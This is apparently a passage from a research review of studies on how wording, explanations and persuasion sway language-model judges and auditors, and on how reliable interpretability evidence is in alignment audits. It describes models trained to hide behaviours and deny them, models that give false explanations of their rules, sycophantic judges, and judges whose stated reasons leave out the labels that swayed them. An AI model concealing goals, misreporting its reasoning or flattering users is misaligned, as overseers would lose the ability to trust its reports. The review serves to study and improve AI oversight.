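Suppose that 32 of the 64 old tosses were heads, and that 12 of 16 new tosses are too. An ideal observer would give the old tosses a weight of 64 and raise the estimated chance of heads from 50% to 55%. An observer who gave them a weight of 9 would raise it to about 65%, and one who gave them a weight of 151 would raise it only to 52%. Neither form of evidence consistently got more weight, and the largest models' weights were no closer to 64 than the smallest models'.

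The most erratic results came from open models answering directly, and the differences shrank when models reasoned first. Three of the open models wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then gave the 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67 in either form. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong total. In a shorter check of commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64. GPT-6 Sol was still sensitive to form, giving the summary 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the record. Claude's reasoning could not be switched off, which may be why it did well.

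People have a related weakness. Li and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tversky in which people's confidence depended more on how extreme the evidence was than on how much there was.

Their method also shows why comparing a model's initial probability estimates is not enough to test causal framing. A model might give a 31% probability of deception after reading either the statistical or the causal write-up of the probe result, but hold that estimate more firmly after the causal one. An experimenter could detect this difference only by adding new evidence, such as an ablation that failed to restore the score.

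### Fact, hearsay and tone

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, measured how much a change of wording shifts a model's probabilities. Each item gave a short scene and a statement that might be true of it, then added one sentence that made the statement more or less likely. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. The added sentence began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that", and was otherwise the same.

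Jhang tested 15 configurations, each a combination of a model, its settings and the way of running it. When the sentence was stated as fact, the probability moved in the right direction on average in all 15. In 13 of them, it moved significantly less when the sentence was hearsay, by 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points. For GPT-6.1 Sol, it moved 25.3 points for a fact and 5.4 points less for hearsay, a reduction of about a fifth. The reduction was about 3 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 4 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the result doesn't depend on small or old models.

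Most of this discount is probably sensible, because an unnamed person may be wrong. Jhang doesn't say how large the discount should be, because the dataset records only the direction in which each sentence should move a reader. A discount can't easily explain movement in the wrong direction, which became more common with hearsay in GPT-6.1 Sol and several other models. The increase in GPT-6.1 Sol, from about 22 to 28 of 240 updates, could be chance. A reader might also take "someone said that" as a hint that the speaker doubts the claim.

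In GPT-6.1 Sol, presenting evidence as hearsay reduced its influence by a third when it counted against a statement and by a tenth when it supported one. Jhang noticed this difference only after seeing the data, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a similar one. If the same pattern holds for safety reports, reporting evidence secondhand could weaken reassuring findings more than alarming ones.

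Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, varied wording much more widely. They took 3,462 facts that models might have learned, replaced each with a falsehood such as "London is the capital of France", and worded each falsehood in 19 ways that differed in grammatical form, source, certainty and tone. They then asked each model whether the true and false statements were correct, and counted how often its answers followed the falsehood instead of what it had learned in training.

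Citing an authority made models significantly more likely than average to accept the falsehood, while attributing it to someone's belief or saying that it "might" be true made them less likely. These responses are reasonable, since sources and hedges are evidence of how reliable a claim is. But formal language, emotional appeals, commands to remember the falsehood and speaking to the model like a child ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London") also worked better than average, though none of these gives any reason to believe the claim. The effect of "definitely" did not differ significantly from average, so models were not just responding to how certain the speaker sounded.

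Some of the apparent persuasion may be models going along with the prompt, since a model told to "suppose" that London is the capital of France, and then asked whether it is, can reasonably answer within the supposition. The results also come from 16 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In two of the three model families, larger models followed the falsehoods less often, and models trained to follow instructions generally resisted them better than versions without that training. Current commercial models would probably resist even better on familiar facts.

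Wording could have more influence, however, when a report describes a finding about a new AI system. A model can reject London as the capital of France because it has learned that the capital is Paris, but it has no stored answer about whether a circuit in an unreleased model causes deception. None of the 19 versions tested a causal verb against a statistical one.

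## Experiments on language models as judges

A model has no stored answer about a new AI system, but it can sometimes check a claim against evidence it is given. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do this when they are also given a reason to believe the claim. The 14 judges were multimodal models, which take images as well as text. Each judge saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, and rated the answer on a four-step scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The benchmark, JUPE, keeps the image, question and answer fixed and varies only the explanation given with the answer.

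### Explanations for right and wrong answers

A language model answered 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models see things that aren't there. It got 96 wrong and 84 right. Judges saw each answer either by itself or with a plain explanation of 80 to 100 words, the model's step-by-step reasoning, or persuasive rewrites of that reasoning. One plain explanation was that Ethiopia had the second-lowest GDP per capita on a chart because its line ended just above Pakistan's, which was the lowest.

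| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive rewrite | 29.9% | 12.6% |

This comes closest to an added mechanism, although the explanations give reasons to believe an answer and not the steps that produce a behavior.

Explanations made judges more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, but that figure greatly understates the harm. When judges had called an answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, they accepted it 36% to 39% of the time after one was added.

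Cai and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate two possible changes in a judge. Discrimination is how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones, and the criterion is how much it takes for the judge to accept an answer. An examiner who lowers the pass mark passes more students without getting any better or worse at telling good work from bad. If *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, then

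discrimination = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(right answers rejected)

criterion = ½ × [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(right answers rejected)]

Plain explanations lowered the average criterion by 0.39 and had no clear effect on average discrimination. Without an explanation, a judge's acceptance was weak evidence that an answer was right (a likelihood ratio of about 1.3), and with one it was slightly weaker (1.2). A rejection became stronger evidence that the answer was wrong, with the ratio rising from 1.8 to 2.4. Someone who knows that a judge has become more lenient can allow for it. The greater risk is comparing two AI models when only one developer's report included an explanation.

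Judges were slightly more likely to reject an answer when the explanation was vague enough to suit any question, and much more likely to reject it when the explanation came from another question. They were therefore responding to text that supported the particular answer, unlike the lay readers who preferred circular explanations when these mentioned the brain.

The eight open models rejected wrong answers about 20 percentage points less often when they saw explanations. Four of the six proprietary models rejected them 4 to 13 points less often. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected them more often, by 2 to 6 points and 6 to 11 points respectively. The proprietary models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so explanations might sway them less in normal use. Being able to answer a question protected the judges only partly. On 70 easy questions, which the judges themselves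 answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive explanations lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

Marking an object in a photograph also made judges more likely to accept a wrong answer. In a separate set of questions about objects in photographs, judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers shown alone and 57.5% when a plain explanation was added. They rejected 50.3% when a red box also marked the object that the answer named and the prompt called the box "Candidate Visual Evidence". The box showed where the object was, but not that it was the right answer. A diagram marking the layers of a supposed deception circuit could similarly make a claim more convincing without showing that it is true.

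Cai and colleagues then tried adding one sentence to the instructions of ten judges that saw persuasive rewrites:

| Condition | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% |
| Explanation, no added sentence | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| "Be conservative" about accepting | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Determine your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
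| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarize the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

Warnings had almost no effect. Asking judges to be conservative recovered 6 of the 16 points lost, but most of that gain came from two small Gemma models, and the other eight judges improved by only 2 points on average. The request also made judges reject more right answers, as a stricter criterion would.

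### Reasons, authority and emotion

JUPE's persuasive rewrites used 41 techniques, including compliments, expert endorsements and threats, and on average they worked no better than plain explanations. Three language models rated how much rhetoric each technique added, and these ratings did not correlate with how much the technique lowered rejection of wrong answers. When the writer could see the image, evidence-based persuasion lowered rejection by 14.9 points, threats by 15.2 and expert endorsement by 13.9. The weakest technique, an appeal to positive emotions, lowered it by 9.1 points.

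Every rewrite had to preserve the original reasoning, so these figures don't show that a threat persuades a judge as well as a reason does. The simplest interpretation is that the reasons accounted for most of the persuasion and the rhetoric added little. Causal framing belongs with the reasons, because a claim like "A deception circuit drives the model's underperformance" offers an explanation for the low scores without appealing to the reader's feelings or to an expert.

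In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested persuasive appeals that add no reasons. Their 14 judges scored incorrect solutions to math problems from 0 to 5, with and without these appeals. The table covers the four judges they report in most detail, each on six sets of problems, which gives 24 results per technique.

| Appeal | Results where the score rose | Average rise in those results |
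|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity ("I made an effort") | 23 of 24 | 2.3% |
| Consistency with the judge's past verdicts | 22 | 3.6% |
| The judge's identity as a logical model | 20 | 2.3% |
| Authority of a math expert | 18 | 2.5% |
| Flattery | 16 | 1.2% |
| Majority opinion | 11 | 1.4% |
| Pity | 7 | 0.9% |

Hwang and colleagues class consistency and majority opinion as appeals to logic. But neither appeal involves the math, so the experiment doesn't test how judges respond to reasons for an answer. The averages also leave out every case where an appeal lowered the score or left it unchanged. GPT-4o, the most robust of the four judges, gave lower scores in 28 of 42 combinations of appeal and problem set, including all six where the appeal claimed that most people agreed with the solution. A judge that lowers its score in response to an irrelevant appeal may be treating the appeal as a sign of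 a weak solution, which is arguably sensible.

The largest rise from a single appeal was modest, from 3.88 to 4.19 in GPT-3.5 Turbo, but appeals could still change a close comparison. When one judge compared pairs of solutions, an appeal to consistency raised a solution's share of wins from 36% to 42%. Telling that judge to ignore persuasion helped against only some appeals, and asking it to reason step by step tended to make the appeals more effective. The tasks and scales differ too much for an exact comparison with JUPE, but reasons that fit the answer seem to sway judges more than bare appeals do.

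### Verdicts that follow the stronger advocate

JUPE's questions and the math problems had correct answers, so accepting a wrong one was an error. But an evaluator who reads that a probe fired on a new model may have no way to check whether the model is deceptive. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) studied legal questions that likewise may have no answer to check against. They chose 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty model judges, some the same model at different reasoning settings, then read the facts with one argument from each side and chose a winner.

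Suttle and Lillis assigned advocates to sides at random, so a judge that ignored the arguments would favor each advocate about half the time. They measure persuadability for a pair of advocates as

persuadability = |wins of one − wins of the other| / (2 × number of trials)

The result for each pair is how far the stronger advocate's win rate exceeds 50%, so 75 wins in 100 trials gives 0.25. Averaged over all pairs, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most lopsided pairing, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. The lowest figures are less striking than they look because, with about 100 trials per pair, one advocate will usually come out ahead by luck. Even a judge that flipped a coin would appear to favor the "stronger" one about 54% of the time.

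These win rates are not error rates, because a fair judge must be open to persuasion by either side, and one advocate may win by raising a relevant point that the other missed. But a judge that always sides with the better writer is deciding on the advocates' skill instead of the merits of the case. Nobody knows the right answers to these cases, so nobody knows the ideal win rate. Similarly, when an LLM judge reads that an odd question format could explain a probe result, the argument should have some influence, but nobody knows how much.

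A judge can be unreliable even if advocates rarely sway it. GPT-5-nano at its lowest reasoning setting was among the least persuadable judges, but reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed its verdict in 58% of trials, compared with 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its resistance to persuasion evidently did not come from a considered view of the case.

The judges behaved differently when they read only one side. Suttle and Lillis had each judge decide a case without arguments, then gave it an argument for the opposite result. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict in 7% to 11% of trials, depending on its settings, while GPT-5-nano switched in 82% and Qwen3-32B with reasoning in 93%. One version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in 11% of trials when it saw the argument alone, but in 55% when the argument came as a user's reply to its earlier verdict. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to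 sycophancy.

A safety report is usually closer to the one-sided trial, because the developer gives only its own account. An evaluator could make it more like a contest by having someone argue for a rival explanation and showing the judge both accounts in both orders. Charles and Kendall found a similar result with people. When shown two opposing causal stories, they made choices that fell between those each story produced alone.

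The legal experiment changed the content and style of the arguments together, so it does not test reworded evidence. Content clearly had some influence. When a model argued against itself and only one side had a summary of the arguments from the real case, that side won more often in all eight contests, though usually by a small margin. But the model judges also seem to have responded to something that people did not. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100. Both rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the model judges did. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated them lowest.

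### Reasons that leave out the cue

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) found in *The Judge Who Never Admits* that an evaluator who reads a judge's reasons would usually miss the influence of irrelevant information. They had six models choose the better of two texts and give a short reason. They attached made-up labels to the texts, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, then swapped the labels and measured how much more often a judge chose the first text when it had the favored label.

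Dates shifted GPT-4o's choices between answers to factual questions by 30 percentage points, but it never mentioned them in its reasons. They shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices between pieces of creative writing by 71 points, and it never mentioned them either. On the factual questions, Gemma 3 27B mentioned dates in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3-235B in 57%, but the dates still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 points. On creative writing, the two models mentioned dates in 0% and 5% of their reasons. Judges also tended to prefer texts labeled as written by a human to texts labeled as written by a language model, and almost never mentioned the label.

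Some of these preferences could be reasonable. A recent answer to a scientific question is more likely to be up to date, and a judge that can't check an answer has some reason to prefer an expert's. The judges were also asked for a concise reason, so leaving out the labels doesn't prove that they would deny the influence if asked directly. But an auditor who read only the reasons would have concluded that the labels hardly mattered. Swapping the labels and comparing the verdicts is a much better check.

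With causal framing, a judge's reasons could mislead in another way. Unlike a date, which is separate from the text, the word "drives" is part of the finding, so a judge might well write that the report identifies a circuit driving the underperformance. That reason would mention the cue, but a reader couldn't tell from it whether the judge would have reached the same verdict if the report had said "fired more often when" instead.

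Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried to prevent such influence by making the judge record its evidence before choosing. In their method, proof-before-preference, the judge writes notes on each text's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and supports them with quoted passages. It then scores the texts using only these notes, which it can no longer change, and the scores determine the ranking.

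The experiment used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as judges. Most of the comparisons were between two summaries with the same content, so neither deserved to win. The researchers first told the judges falsely which summary came from a language model and which came from older software, then revealed the true labels. Judges that gave a direct verdict, or that considered the four criteria without locking their notes, changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time. Judges using proof-before-preference changed theirs 5% to 22% of the time.

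Much of this improvement may come from ties. Without labels, judges using the method declared a tie in 82% to 94% of comparisons, while judges giving a direct verdict almost never did. A tie was the right answer for these summaries, but a judge that often declares ties might miss a real difference elsewhere. Tapwal and colleagues also give no confidence intervals. JUPE's instruction to determine an answer first is a simpler version of the same idea. It helped only a little, perhaps because nothing made the judges follow it. A judge of a safety report could start by noting what the developer measured and whether anyone intervened, with a quotation for each point.

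### Good explanations that don't help

Explanations might still be worth their risks if they helped judges decide. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quality Without Usefulness*, using forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations of the forecasts, using a method whose output had scored over 4 out of 5 for quality in an earlier study. The same two models acted as judges in five experiments. Judges always saw the data behind the forecast, and in most experiments only some also saw an explanation of the forecast.

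| Task | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast changes with its inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five other weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognize forecasts made from distorted data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

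In the fourth experiment, the explanations accompanied only the five practice weeks. Only the last of the five differences was statistically significant, and in that case explanations halved the judges' success. The explanations had described forecasts from distorted data as if the forecasts made sense. On normal data, judges correctly called forecasts reliable slightly more often with explanations (98.3%) than without (95.0%).

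The last experiment repeats the pattern in JUPE. With explanations, the judges were readier to call any forecast reliable, which does the most harm when the forecast is unreliable. They could still tell reliable forecasts from unreliable ones about as well as before, with discrimination of about 1.1 in both conditions by the formula that Cai and colleagues use.

In the second experiment, some judges saw an explanation written for a different week. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without an explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. The increase for the wrong explanation just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), and confidence did not differ significantly between the two explanations. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raised confidence regardless of its content. The evidence for this is not strong, since the right explanation did not raise confidence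 significantly in the first experiment. JUPE's judges mostly noticed when an explanation belonged to another question, but two weeks of electricity data look much more alike than two charts. A model auditor has also cited internal evidence from the wrong case.

### What this predicts for causal wording

None of these experiments gave judges the same evidence in both causal and statistical language. Tapwal and colleagues came closest in another test, where they rewrote one of two summaries in a more assertive tone without changing its facts. This changed how confident the summary sounded, but not whether it claimed a cause. The assertive version gained 4 to 11 percentage points when judges gave a direct verdict, 8 to 14 when they considered the four criteria first, and at most 2 with proof-before-preference. "Drives" sounds more certain than "fired more often when", so a causal write-up might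 gain something from tone alone, at least with small open models.

Larger models may not respond to tone in this way. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their view. Eight models read 3,016 pairs of replies, one successful and one not, and judged whether each reply would change the poster's mind. Replies with more words like "certainly" were more likely to persuade people but not models. People also favored replies that introduced new material, while models favored replies that stayed close to the original post.

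The models' judgments differed from the posters' 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each label records one person's reaction, so other people would sometimes have disagreed with it too. But the models agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters, so asking several models for a verdict is not much like asking several people. The results are also a reason not to assume that LLM judges will respond to causal framing as lay people or officials do, but they can't show whether models prefer statistical or causal arguments, because Chen and colleagues put both in the same category.

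The experiments suggest that replacing "fired more often when" with "drives" would sway most LLM judges slightly, and perhaps not sway the strongest at all, though none of these studies tested the strongest judges. Adding a paragraph on how the circuit suppresses correct answers would probably sway judges more, because it gives them specific reasons to believe the claim. They would then accept more claims of deception, both true and false.

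When most models are honest, a shift of that kind can lead a judge to wrongly flag many of them. Suppose an LLM judge reviews the 1,000 models from the earlier example, 100 of which are deceptive, and all 1,000 are reported to be deceptive. If adding an explanation had the same effect as JUPE's plain explanations, the judge would correctly flag about 11 more deceptive models and wrongly flag about 114 more honest ones.

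## Audits with and without evidence from inside the model

The explanations that swayed LLM judges in those experiments were ordinary prose. In an audit of an AI model, the explanation may instead come from interpretability tools, and the judge may be an LLM auditor, which investigates a case and writes up its findings. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) tested how an auditor's reports change when it receives evidence from inside another model.

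### One auditor, ten kinds of evidence

Yoo had Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, audit 60 passages from AI laws and policies, including the EU AI Act and China's rules on recommendation algorithms. For each passage, the model had to identify the main issues and obligations, quote the text and cite evidence for its findings. It audited each passage ten times with the same instructions, and only the evidence supplied with the passage changed. This produced 600 reports.

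The black-box package listed the sentences with the most words like "risk" and "compliance". The white-box package described how another small model, Gemma 2 2B, processed the passage. Some entries came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into a few features out of many thousands, each with a readable label such as "transparency". Other entries came from the logit lens or steering, and the rest were plain-English guesses at what the features meant.

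A hybrid package combined the black-box and white-box entries. In another condition, the white-box entries came from a different passage without the auditor's knowledge. The other six conditions gave the auditor the passage alone or a single tool's output.

Reviewers wrote a reference answer for each passage before seeing any reports. They then scored the reports from the four main conditions on a scale of 1 to 5. The grounding score measures how well a report ties its claims to the passage. The misuse score measures how much a report reads too much into internal evidence or relies on irrelevant evidence, so a lower score is better.

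| Evidence | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| White-box | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| White-box, wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

The auditor made 3.87 citations per report with black-box evidence and 10.13 with white-box evidence. The white-box reports were less well grounded in 53 of the 60 cases, and no more correct. The white-box package averaged 19.70 entries and the black-box package only 3.27, so the extra citations don't show that the auditor preferred internal evidence. It made more than one citation per black-box entry, but only about one for every two white-box entries.

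Even the correct white-box package provided little evidence of what a law requires, because it described how Gemma processed the law. Yoo instructed the auditor to treat the passage as the main source of truth and the entries as hypotheses or pointers, and to cite an entry only if it directly supported a finding. A careful auditor would probably have cited very few entries.

The hybrid reports were more useful than the black-box reports in 17 cases, less useful in 3 and equally useful in 40. Sentences from the passage may have kept the auditor focused on the text, but the hybrid package was also the largest, at 22.97 entries. Yoo therefore considers the result promising, but not proof that anchoring the auditor to the text works.

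### Evidence from the wrong case

When the internal evidence belonged to another passage, the auditor still made 9.65 citations per report. JUPE's judges, by contrast, had mostly noticed when an explanation belonged to another question. Yoo's auditor cited 93.2% of the available sparse autoencoder labels when they belonged to the passage and 95.9% when they didn't. A citation is therefore practically no evidence of whether a label is relevant (the likelihood ratio is 93.2/95.9, or 0.97). These rates are based on few labels, since the white-box reports cited only 68 in total, or about one per report.

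The wrong evidence also made the reports less accurate. One passage from the Chinese rules requires inspectors to keep what they learn confidential and lets the public file complaints. With the wrong evidence, the auditor found part of the confidentiality duty but supported it with another passage's entries about transparency. In a passage from the EU AI Act, it missed part of the rule that certain systems always count as high-risk if they profile people.

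Of these 60 reports, 39 scored at least 4 for correctness and at least 4 for misuse, and only 3 of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. A supervisor who checked only the conclusions could easily have approved the other 36.

All 60 reports with the wrong evidence scored 5 for misuse, so the figure of 39 is only the number that scored at least 4 for correctness. Every black-box report scored 1 for misuse, but those reports had no internal evidence to misuse. All 60 white-box reports scored 4 for usefulness. These uniform scores suggest that the reviewers were partly judging the type of evidence rather than the individual report. On a subset of 20 passages, two reviewers gave the same correctness score only 48% of the time. The lack of warnings is firmer evidence of a problem, because it depends much less on the reviewers' judgment.

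Yoo also ran an intervention on Gemma but did not show the auditor the results. Gemma answered two-choice questions about how binding a rule was or who had authority under it. Yoo then copied parts of Gemma's internal state from one version of a question into an altered version and measured how much of the original preference between the answers this restored. For questions about how binding a rule was, copying the state at the end of the prompt restored 20% of the preference at layer 7 and 14% at layer 8, both above a 9% threshold based on random locations. The effect disappeared when the prompt had a different introduction, and no location passed the test for questions about authority. The main result used only six pairs of questions on each topic. The intervention therefore supported one narrow claim about Gemma, while the auditor relied on broad labels such as "accountability".

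The experiment used one small auditor, and a stronger model might notice the mismatch. It also had the auditor interpret policy passages rather than judge alignment. In an alignment audit, evidence from inside the model would be more relevant, because the model is under investigation. But the auditor would have no passage to check its conclusion against, so irrelevant evidence could mislead it more. Yoo suggests a follow-up in which the auditor would see the internal evidence as numbers, with the readable labels hidden. This would come closer to comparing causal and statistical framing.

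### Plausible explanations of random networks

A label can also mislead when it comes from the right case. One check is to run the same tool on a network that can't have learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to track the emotions in the pictures, because it made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for those that would look significant by chance.

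The paper reports a similar result for BERT, an early language model. With random weights, BERT has learned nothing about films or opinions, yet a probe on its activations could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. This is possible because random layers still pass on traces of the words in the review. The paper therefore recommends comparing a trained network with random copies of it instead of with guessing:

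p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

A small *p* means that random copies rarely match the trained network. With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is about 0.01. Probes for sentiment in trained BERT beat guessing at every layer, but did not differ significantly from probes on random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test in the middle layers. In another model, probes for the locations of places passed in the final layers. The test separates what a model has learned from what was already in its input. If a deception probe worked equally well on a randomized copy of the model, it would probably be picking up the wording of the prompts.

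Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested the kind of labels that Yoo's auditor cited. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models, some trained and some with random weights. A language model wrote a label for each feature, and the researchers scored the label by how well it predicted where the feature would be active. In the larger models, labels for the random models scored about as well as labels for the trained ones. When the researchers replaced the input words with random noise, scores fell to about chance.

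The features did differ in that those in random networks mostly responded to one or a few specific words, while those in trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers. A label like "mentions of risk" can therefore correctly describe when a feature is active without showing that the model has learned anything about risk.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the tool instead of the network. They trained sparse autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values, or kept close to them, and compared these with fully trained ones:

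| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Usefulness of single features as probes | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behavior | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last test, an intervention, also failed to separate the two kinds. The models studied included Gemma 2 2B, which Yoo also used. On artificial data whose true features were known, three of the four designs tested found only 7% to 9% of those features, despite reproducing 71% of the variation in the data. These results show that good scores on the usual tests don't establish that a label is right, though they don't prove that any particular label is wrong.

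Causal methods can also mislead when a network can produce the same behavior in more than one way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny network. Parts A and B each copy the input, and the output is on if either part is on. A common way to test a proposed circuit is to keep it and ablate everything else. If the researcher keeps only A, the network still gives the right output, and the same is true of B. One team could therefore report that circuit A drives the behavior and another that circuit B does, each supported by a successful experiment. Switching off only A would reveal the mistake, since the behavior would continue. Even when a study includes an intervention, readers need to know which alternatives it ruled out.

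### What a tool can add to a model's own account

Auditors also need to know how much a tool improves their predictions. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Pando* with 720 small models they had trained to follow known rules. Each model read ten facts and answered yes or no. In one scenario, the facts describe a request to an AI system, and the question is whether the system will violate a safety policy. The rule might be that the system violates the policy if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

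A third of the models learned to explain their answers truthfully. Another third learned to give false explanations based on facts that played no part in the rule, for example that the user lacked authorization. The rest learned to answer without explaining. An auditor saw ten of a model's answers, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict its answers to 90 new questions. GPT-5.1 worked out a rule from the evidence, and GPT-4.1 applied it.

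The researchers controlled the explanations because a model may simply reveal its rule when asked. A tool that prompts it to do so would then appear to have found something inside the model that an ordinary question could have brought out. They express the limit on what internal evidence can add as a bound:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here X is a new question, Y is the model's answer to it, W is the tool's output, D is the set of answers already seen, and V is the model's own explanation. The term I is conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already has D, V and X. The gain is the difference between the best possible accuracy with W and without it. If W adds 0.02 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the gain is at most 10 percentage points. If W adds none, as when a coin flip decides the causal verb,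 the gain is zero.

Extra evidence can improve a guess only by changing the probability of each answer. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits how much those probabilities can change, on average, for a given amount of information.

The actual gain in accuracy may be much smaller than the bound. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, the deception probe's result carries about 0.07 nats of information about whether a model is deceptive, which allows a gain of up to 19 percentage points. The actual gain is zero, because a model that sets off the probe is still 69% likely to be honest, so the best guess is "honest" whatever the probe shows. Yet the same probe was worth 140 points in the release decision, where the two kinds of mistake carried different penalties. An experiment that measures only accuracy can therefore miss much of the value of internal evidence.

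The auditors in Pando predicted the following percentages of answers correctly:

| Evidence besides the ten answers | Model gives no explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
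| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

A gradient estimates how much the model's answer would change if the input changed slightly. RelP (relevance patching), a related method, approximates the effect of swapping internal states. These two methods raised accuracy by about 3 to 5 points when explanations were absent or false, and the other tools gave no reliable gain. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points, so even these gains were modest. A model's true explanation of its rule was at least as useful as any tool.

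RelP helped more with finding the facts that mattered. When models gave no explanation, it raised the auditor's score for naming the right facts from 61.6% to 78.4%. The auditor could often tell, for example, that the risk estimate mattered without working out that the threshold was 70.

Accuracy was only slightly lower with false explanations, 73.1% compared with 75.0%, and the difference could be due to chance. But the false explanations affected the rules the auditor proposed. Facts from the false explanation appeared in 21.8% of those rules, compared with 15.2% expected by chance.

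Zhong and colleagues also examined why most of the tools failed. For some of the models, they scored how strongly each tool's output pointed to each fact. Whether a fact was part of the rule explained 56% of the variation in RelP's scores beyond what the fact and its value explained, compared with 19% for gradients and only 2% for the logit lens. Which fact was being scored explained 47% of the variation in the logit lens scores. The logit lens mostly showed that the model was processing a fact, such as a car's color, whether or not that fact affected its answer.

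The two methods that helped are the closest to interventions, because they estimate what would happen if something changed. Circuit tracing, whose output looks most like a description of a mechanism, did not help. This comparison concerns the content of the evidence rather than its wording, but it gives auditors a reason to ask how a circuit's parts affect the answer before trusting a diagram of the circuit.

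Better tools might help the auditor more, but an AI research agent spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve it and gained only 1 or 2 points over RelP. The models were small and their rules were simple, so real audits may be harder. But the auditor couldn't choose its own questions, while a real auditor could ask questions to follow up on a tool's results.

### Searching for hidden behaviors

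*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) lets auditors choose their own questions. It includes 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each of which had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests, and had learned not to admit it. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess matched the hidden behavior.

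The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tools were black-box. In one, a helper model wrote varied fragments of text for the model with the hidden behavior to continue, which raised success to 58.0%. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behavior from documents and had weaker training against confessing. On models with stronger training against confessing, auditors did 3 to 4 percentage points worse with white-box tools than with chat alone.

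The worst result came from an intervention that steered models toward honesty. It reduced success to 22.3%, apparently because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which sent the auditor after false leads. A developer could truthfully write that amplifying an honesty signal caused a model to admit to a hidden goal, and readers might conclude that the goal was real, even though the experiment would have shown only what caused the confession.

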